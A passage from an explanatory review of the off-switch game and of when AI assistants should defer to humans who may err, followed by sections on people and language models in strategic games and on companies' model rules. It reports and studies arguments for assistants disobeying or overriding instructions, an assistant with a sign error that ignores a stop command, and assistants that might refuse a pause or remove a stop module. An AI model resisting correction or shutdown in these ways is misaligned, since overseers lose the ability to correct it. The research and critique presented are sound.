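| 50% | 0 | 5 − 10e | 50% |
| 30% | 4 | 7 − 10e | 30% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant should defer to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the assistant would be if it acted. An assistant that is surer of itself therefore tolerates less human error.

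Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume the person follows the logit rule. At λ = 0.1, such a person misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, so the assistant should defer if there is a 30% chance that the action is worth −10, but not if the chance is 10%.

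A designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less sure of itself, but this makes the assistant less valuable. Suppose the action is in fact bad 5% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9 on average and deferring 8.5. If the assistant wrongly put the chance that the action is bad at 30%, it would defer and lose 0.5 on average. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

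### Unequal stakes and unequal errors

A person may be more likely to block a good action than to allow a bad one, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this and drop the assumption that the assistant's beliefs follow a bell curve. With a slip in their printed formulas corrected, acting is better than deferring when

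P(good) × P(person wrongly blocks) × average gain > P(bad) × P(person rightly blocks) × average loss

Asking a person for approval changes the result only when they block the action, because an action they allow has the same result as acting without asking. Asking someone who approves everything without reading it therefore adds nothing, even though they never block a good action.

Under this rule, the assistant should also tolerate more human error when the possible loss is larger. With a 10% chance of the bad case, raising the loss from 10 to 50 raises the limit on the person's error rate from 10% to about 36%. The limit is much lower in an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), where the possible loss is small. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel and thinks the booking's value to the person is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. It is therefore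 90% sure that the booking is good, and a bad booking loses only 5 on average. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, where e is the share of the person's answers that are misleading, so the assistant should stop deferring once e exceeds about 1.2%.

Wängberg and colleagues' rule can mislead if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, although they present it as valid for any pattern of errors. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the person wrongly blocks a fifth of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19. Multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average value (10) gives a loss of 1 per good action, but the real loss is 0.1.

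### Learning from the person who errs

In these models, the assistant's beliefs are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an assistant that forms its beliefs from the person's earlier choices. In the paper's example, the person compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant estimates how much they would like each amount, then decides whether to switch them to a new recipe, keep their usual one, or let them choose. The person perceives each recipe's quality with random error, so they often confuse recipes that are about equally good.

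A person's mistakes make their answer less reliable, which is a reason not to defer. But mistakes also make the person's earlier choices less informative, so the assistant is less sure of its own judgement, which is a reason to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person makes such mistakes, an assistant that is certain of the person's tastes never defers. An uncertain assistant may still not defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty in different ways and made similar decisions to one another.

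Benavoli and colleagues also consider goals that have no common scale. A new recipe, for example, may taste better but be less healthy. One option then beats another only if it does so on every goal. Deferring to a faultless person is still never beaten if the assistant is uncertain, and deferring to someone who errs is always beaten if the assistant is certain. If the person errs and the assistant is uncertain, the answer depends on the case. Sometimes no option beats the others, so the theory does not determine which one the assistant should choose. The researchers expect an assistant to defer more often when it has several goals to estimate, because that is harder than estimating one.

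Forcing people to rank two options they can't compare can make them look unreliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that they may choose one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes people rank all options on a single scale will interpret this as error, and may defer less as a result. A designer can avoid the problem by letting people answer that neither option is better.

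### The case for overriding mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that an assistant serves people better if it sometimes disobeys. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The researchers prove that if an assistant has a correct model and infers what the person wants from all their orders so far, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, the best assistant will sometimes disobey.

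In the folder example, suppose again that the person was working in A an hour ago, but that the assistant now starts with odds of 19 to 1 that they want B deleted. The person, who errs one time in ten, then tells it to delete A. The odds are still about 2 to 1 in favour of B. Deleting A at once is worth −10.4 on average and deleting B instead is worth 0.4, but showing the person what A contains and waiting for a yes is worth 6.6. So the assistant isn't justified in overriding an instruction just because it is probably wrong.

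### The case against relying on the assistant's estimate

The argument for overriding a person depends on the assistant's beliefs being correct. Milli and colleagues also tested an assistant that didn't know about some of the things a person cares about. It obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an assistant that always obeyed. For example, if an assistant knows that people delete folders to free up space but not that they also do so for privacy, a sensible instruction to delete a small private folder will look like a mistake. Having the assistant consider things the person didn't care about was much less harmful, because it made the assistant more obedient and still let it learn the person's goals eventually.

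Neth makes a related objection. The off-switch game seemed to offer a way to control an assistant without correctly specifying people's preferences in advance. But if people can give misleading answers, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it hears from the person. A good prior is probably as hard to specify as people's preferences. Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior may be right not to defer. But an assistant with a strange prior would reason the same way and might make an irreversible change, such as turning the sky permanently orange as a side effect of stopping climate change.

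*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. In the paper's game, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise, and a safe action is always worth 1. One assistant in ten has a sign error and calculates the −50 as +54. It chooses the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores an instruction to stop because it calculates that both possible outcomes are good. The −50 occurs in 5% of games, enough to make the average payoff negative however well the person plays.

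If the designer instead hard-codes the assistant to obey a stop instruction, the person can ask for the safe action and then stop any assistant that starts the risky one, which raises the average payoff to 0.9. This fails again if the faulty assistant can avoid the situation where the stop instruction works. Carey therefore calls for a small, verified module that can stop the assistant even if the rest of its program is wrong, and a design that gives the assistant no reason to remove the module.

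Another approach is to rank goals so that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes such a ranking after proving that maximising a single total reward cannot meet all of its conditions for accepting correction in every environment it considers. Benavoli and colleagues also give instructions to stop strict priority over the task. The equilibrium refinements described earlier used the same kind of alphabetical ordering, but they put the task first and considered mistakes only to break ties.

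A strict rule also makes the assistant obey accidental stop commands. Suppose a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 100, and the person misjudges 5% of actions. The table shows the result for an assistant that is 99.9% sure the action is good.

| Real chance that the action is good | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, as the assistant believes | 9.89 | 9.49 |
| 90% | −1.00 | 8.05 |

Deferring loses 0.4 if the assistant's confidence is justified and gains about 9 if it is not, so it is the better rule if the assistant is overconfident to this degree in more than about 4% of such cases. The argument for a strict rule of deferring is therefore strong when a bad action could do great harm, and weaker when the possible harm and benefit are about equal.

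### Replies to the fragility argument

The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the result that an AI in an assistance game always defers to human correction: the game lasts one round, the person is rational, and giving feedback takes no time or effort. If any of these assumptions fails, the assistant may not always defer. But the post also argues that the failures may be mild, because an assistant that ignores an instruction to stop will often wait or look for more information, and is unlikely to go ahead with the action the person just rejected.

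One commenter replies that human error is mostly harmless if the assistant knows exactly how the person errs, and that the real danger is a wrong model of the person or their values. One of the post's contributors responds that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but agrees that a wrong model is especially troublesome once the assistant has become certain. For example, an assistant convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream may treat their request for chocolate as a mistake. As the assistant becomes more certain, it tolerates a lower rate of human error, and the person can no longer correct it by objecting.

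Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to protect against this. The assistant obeys every order at first, while checking whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If the orders and the model's choices differ too often, the assistant concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

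Carey replies that the trial period relies on the same model that may be wrong. Suppose an assistant can't tell archiving a folder from deleting it, and records both as "remove". If the person archives a folder every day, the assistant predicts "remove" perfectly, passes the trial and then permanently deletes folders. A trial period can reveal some faults, but it can't replace a stop instruction that works independently of the model.

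### Asking, delaying and undoing

A cautious assistant need not choose between obeying and overriding. It can ask, but each question takes some of the person's time and attention. If a question lowers the payoff by c, deferring in the game with payoffs of 10 and −10 is better than acting only when

10 × (chance that the action is bad − e) > c

With c = 0.5, the limit on the person's error rate falls by five percentage points. If the chance of the bad case is below 5%, asking isn't worthwhile even if the person never makes mistakes. More generally, Benavoli and colleagues find that when communication carries a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise an assistant for communicating with them.

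The attention that deferring requires grows quickly in long tasks. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. It would do nothing its owner didn't want, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. Asking for approval of a whole plan takes fewer questions, but people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step. Small steps can also be hard to judge. As the commenter points out, nobody could tell whether it was safe to send a particular string of bits over the internet.

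*The Oversight Game* (2025) applies the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps, with the off-switch game as a special case. The assistant learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low. It therefore asks fewer questions, but the method still relies on it to recognise which steps are risky.

Giving the person a better set of answers to choose from can also make each question more useful. In a game of 100 rounds, if the person rejects the assistant's first proposal by telling it to shut off, the assistant has a reason to ignore the instruction, because it could use the remaining rounds to propose something else. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* solves this by adding "wait" as a third answer. The person can then reject one action without ending the game, and the assistant can infer from an instruction to shut off that it has nothing better to propose.

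An assistant can avoid asking for confirmation by making an action reversible. Suppose it moves the named folder to a bin that empties after 30 days. A right instruction is worth the full 10. A wrong one is worth 4 if the person notices in time and restores the folder, and −20 if they don't. If people notice nine out of ten mistakes, the plan is worth 10 − 8.4e, where e is the person's error rate, and it is better than confirming first for anyone who errs less than about 31% of the time. If they notice only half, the limit falls to 12.5%. The plan still depends on the person's attention, but only after a mistake. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

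Stopping is usually easier to reverse than acting, so an assistant can question an order to delete something but immediately obey an order to pause. The assistant in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) behaves roughly like this in simple models. It sometimes asks for confirmation in case a command is a mistake, and it usually lets people pause it. But it may refuse if it estimates that a pause would take too much power away from people who rely on it. That exception could protect a passenger in a moving car, but it again makes the person's control depend on the assistant's estimate.

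## Do the results hold for language-model assistants?

Most of the assistants described so far planned with an explicit model of the person, with a setting such as an error rate or a precision. A language model has no such setting. Whatever it has learned about people's mistakes is spread across its parameters, so a designer can discover it only by testing the model. People may also behave differently towards a chatbot than towards another person. If so, error rates measured in interactions between people would be a poor guide.

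### How people play against language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, for a prize of £3. The students first played against each other and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who guessed 0, the equilibrium guess, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

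Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. Six of them said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although nothing in the game rewards cooperation.

Some of the change may have come from practice, since every student played against people before playing against the models. In one of the four sessions, students played the matching game against people first, when they had the least experience. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks to 4.1 and could be due to chance.

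The students overestimated the models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, which is what a level-0 player guesses on average. But the error did no harm in this game, because any guess below 50 beats two players who both guess 50. In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025), people playing against others who had an AI adviser also overestimated the AI, and they reasoned at higher levels as a result.

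Overestimating AI could do more damage when the AI is an assistant. Suppose a person with a precision of 0.1 knows that the assistant will delete a folder at once, but believes it would notice nine out of ten wrong instructions and delete the right folder instead. The person then expects a mistake to lower the payoff by 3 on average, not 30, and under the logit rule gives a wrong instruction 43% of the time instead of 4.7%. If the assistant notices none of these mistakes, acting at once is worth about −2.8. Neither experiment tested this kind of carelessness.

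People do not always adjust to a language model at all. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments of a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever visits a state more often wins it. About 200 people entered each tournament. The first had only human players, the second added some language-model strategies, and the third had equal numbers of both.

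The researchers counted how many states received more than 11 trips, which is roughly an even share, and treated giving up more states as a sign of deeper reasoning. The most common human strategy was to concentrate on five states, which they call level 4. It made up 54.6% of human strategies in the first tournament, 50.2% in the second and 48.3% in the third. Players who expected the models to allocate trips simply and evenly could have changed strategy to exploit this, but few did.

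People took all the top ten places in both mixed tournaments, against models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the third tournament, 27% of the models' strategies were at level 0, compared with 7% of the people's. However, the people were volunteers recruited through the researchers' own YouTube and social media channels, and the main prize was a signed book. Some may have entered the same strategy three times to save effort. The two kinds of experiment also differ in how obvious a clever opponent's move is. In the guessing game, players who expect more reasoning from their opponents have a reason to guess lower, but in the tournament that expectation doesn't favor any particular allocation.

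### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

If people and AI systems behave differently, predicting how they act together may require a different equilibrium concept. In October 2026, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian proposed one in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Their concept builds on Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends each player's action to them. The recommendations form an equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by ignoring theirs. Unlike in quantal response equilibrium, one player's action can be statistically related to the other's.

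The new concept lets players follow recommendations that are slightly bad for them. Write ρ(a, b) for the probability that a player takes action a while the other takes b, and u for the player's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ ρ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ γ(a), summed over the other player's actions b

Each action a of each player has its own slack γ(a), which limits how much the player could gain on average by switching from a to a′. Many sets of probabilities can satisfy these limits, so the definition selects the one with the highest entropy, which comes closest to making all combinations of actions equally likely. Zhao and colleagues prove that exactly one such solution always exists. This solution is a correlated equilibrium when there is no slack and random play when there is enough slack.

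In the folder example, suppose the person sees the assistant's plan and the slack for a wrong instruction is 1.5. If a mistake lowers the payoff by d, the condition becomes error rate × d ≤ 1.5. The highest-entropy choice is then an error rate of 1.5/d, capped at 50%.

| Assistant's plan | Cost of a wrong instruction | Chance of a wrong instruction | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30 | 5% | 8.5 |
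| Act with a partial backup | 24 | 6.25% | 8.5 |
| Confirm first | 2 | 50% | 7 |
| Delete every copy | 1,000 | 0.15% | 8.5 |

Errors become rarer as the loss they cause grows, but only in proportion to that loss. The average loss therefore never exceeds 1.5, and a catastrophic plan scores exactly as well as a mild one. This rule is less dangerous than the logit rule, under which deleting every copy scored best, but a designer still could not use it to rule that plan out. The calculation also assumes the same slack for all four plans. Zhao and colleagues fit new slacks to each game after rescaling its payoffs, so their results do not show whether this assumption holds.

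They compared the concept with logit quantal response equilibrium on 12 games with two options per player. The table gives the average KL divergence between each theory's fitted probabilities and the recorded choices, so lower is better.

| Players | Cases | Correlated version | Logit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Language models with each other | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
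| People with language models | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The older concept fits better in the last row, but those figures don't come from people playing against a language model. Zhao and colleagues multiplied how often people chose each option against other people by how often a model chose each option in separate one-off questions. Multiplying makes the choices independent by construction, so the new concept's main advantage could not improve its fit. The data also don't capture how people might play differently if they knew the other player was an AI.

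The better fit to people's play with each other is also weak evidence. In each of these games, the correlated version has four adjustable slacks, while the logit version has one precision parameter. Four outcomes have only three independent frequencies, so the correlated version has more parameters than there are frequencies to fit. All the comparisons also use the same data for fitting and scoring, whereas Wright and Leyton-Brown used held-out games.

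Both concepts describe language models much less well than they describe people. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5, answered each question once with no history, while the people had played 200 rounds. Experience may therefore explain part of the gap. The idea of correlated actions still makes sense for an assistant, because a conversation gives both sides shared information to act on. Testing this idea would require recordings of people and assistants working together.

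### What language models expect of people

A language model that helps someone has to predict what that person will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had faced each choice. The researchers asked language models what a participant would choose, then compared the answers with people's real choices and with the option that pays most on average.

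| Model, reasoning step by step | Correlation with the best-paying option | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The more capable models' predictions almost matched expected-value calculations, which describe people's choices poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

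Reasoning step by step also made the predictions too definite. In a sample of 1,000 choices, the models gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose the same option. For Llama 3 70B, the typical error in the predicted share of people rose from 34 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning to 40 with it. An assistant that made this mistake with the folders would expect no wrong instructions.

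A model's assumption that people choose rationally can be hard to notice in conversation, because people tend to assume the same thing when they interpret each other's choices. In a second test, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with the ones people make about each other. A model can therefore seem to understand people well and still predict their behavior badly.

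These models date from 2024, but later ones show a similar tendency in the guessing game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the game that researchers had already run with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. In the version where the target was two thirds of the average and the opponents were students, people had guessed 36.7 on average. The models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 16.2.

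A low guess doesn't by itself show that a model is wrong about people. If 17 students average 36.7, the best guess for an eighteenth player is about 24, so the two GPT-4o models, at about 22, were close to that guess. Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8 makes sense only if the students are nearly perfect reasoners. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so it is unclear whether the answers reflect the model's own play or its prediction of how students play.

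The models adjusted their guesses to the description of their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 27.9 against people with low scores. An assistant could in principle use this ability to plan differently for a tired user or a beginner, but it would have to be told, or work out, which kind of user it had.

More capable models may not behave more like people. Among older Llama models, the average guess in the two-thirds game with students fell from 53 for the smallest to 34 for one with 70 billion parameters and 18 for one with 405 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model was much closer to the human average than the largest one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a similar pattern in recent studies, in which more capable models move towards Nash equilibrium and away from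 human behaviour. It adds that changing a model's settings can partly reproduce the spread of people's choices, but not the reasoning behind those choices.

Models can also fail to reproduce how people respond to a change in circumstances. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, while Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Researchers who used these models as simulated users would miss the drop in cooperation or predict a rise.

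### Correcting the model's picture of people

*General Social Agents* shows that a designer can improve these predictions without much data. The researchers wrote instructions for GPT-4o that described people at different levels of strategic reasoning, then chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the 11-to-20-shekel game. Instructions based on historical figures or personality types could match the choices in one version of the game but not in others.

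For the main test, *General Social Agents* defined a population of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the instructed models gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. The researchers had fixed the instructions months before they created the games, so they could not have adjusted the instructions to fit them.

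This combines two of the methods for choosing h. Level-k theory supplies the kinds of people, a small set of data determines their proportions, and the language model predicts what each kind would do in an unfamiliar game. It also shows that a model can make better predictions than its default ones. But all the games resemble the one that supplied the data, and predicting which number a stranger will choose is very different from predicting which file someone will forget to mention.

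### What happened when people asked for medical advice

A randomised trial shows how much can go wrong when real people use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

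| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Participants often gave the chatbot only some of the symptoms, and when it suggested a relevant condition, they often left that condition out of their final answer.

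A person who leaves out a symptom has misjudged what the assistant needs to know, and how much harm this does depends on the assistant's model of the person. Suppose 20% of people with a headache have a dangerous condition that always causes a stiff neck, and nobody else has a stiff neck. If the assistant assumes that 95% of people with a stiff neck would mention it, a message that doesn't mention one lowers its estimate of the probability of the condition to 1.2%. If only half actually would, the true probability is 11%. An assistant that wrongly assumes 95% has little reason to ask about the neck, even though the answer would show whether the person has the condition.

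The second breakdown resembles the problem of deferring to a person who may be wrong. The person makes the final decision, and in this trial they often passed over a correct suggestion. This does not show that the chatbot should decide instead, because it reached 94.9% when given a complete description, which real users did not provide. Even with that description, it recommended the right action only a little more than half the time. The chatbot would do better to present fewer possibilities and check that the person understands which is urgent.

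Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people. This could be because language models portray people as more rational than they are, but the trial did not test that explanation. The finding also weakens the evidence from tests with scripted speakers, such as Bila and colleagues' test, in which the speaker left out details according to a rule that an assistant could learn.

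The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But more medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem, since the models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when they were given the facts. The Minecraft study is more encouraging because people did benefit from an assistant trained to infer their goal. But that assistant could watch what people built, so it did not depend on what they thought to tell it.

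### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and both sets of rules address unclear or mistaken instructions. Neither company says its rules apply the five methods, so the comparisons here are interpretations.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. When a request is unclear, the model should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and mention what else it would help to know. It should be more careful with actions that have side effects, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and check with the user when a mistake would have serious consequences. If an instruction seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should point this out and then respect the user's decision.

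Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar advice. It says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, Claude should avoid holding up the work with questions, for example by making choices that people can reverse. Before a destructive action, though, pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude can object to an instruction it thinks is mistaken, but should generally respect people's decisions about their own affairs.

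Weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking a question is the same calculation as in the folder example. The result is a best response to some model of the person, but neither document gives the error rate. The preference for reversible steps is closest to robust planning because it limits the damage for many kinds of people at once. Anthropic's advice on literal and liberal readings addresses how much a person meant to convey, as level-k models do, but doesn't involve estimating anyone's level.

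Neither set of rules resembles an equilibrium refinement, under which an assistant would never take up a user's time with a question just to guard against a rare mistake. Neither set includes an instruction to assume, as in quantal response, that people are more careful when more is at stake.

Both companies let the model judge how likely the user is to be mistaken. A model that underestimates this can follow either company's rules and still act when it should have asked. Rules about when to ask therefore need to be paired with measurements of how often real users are wrong on each kind of task the model takes on.
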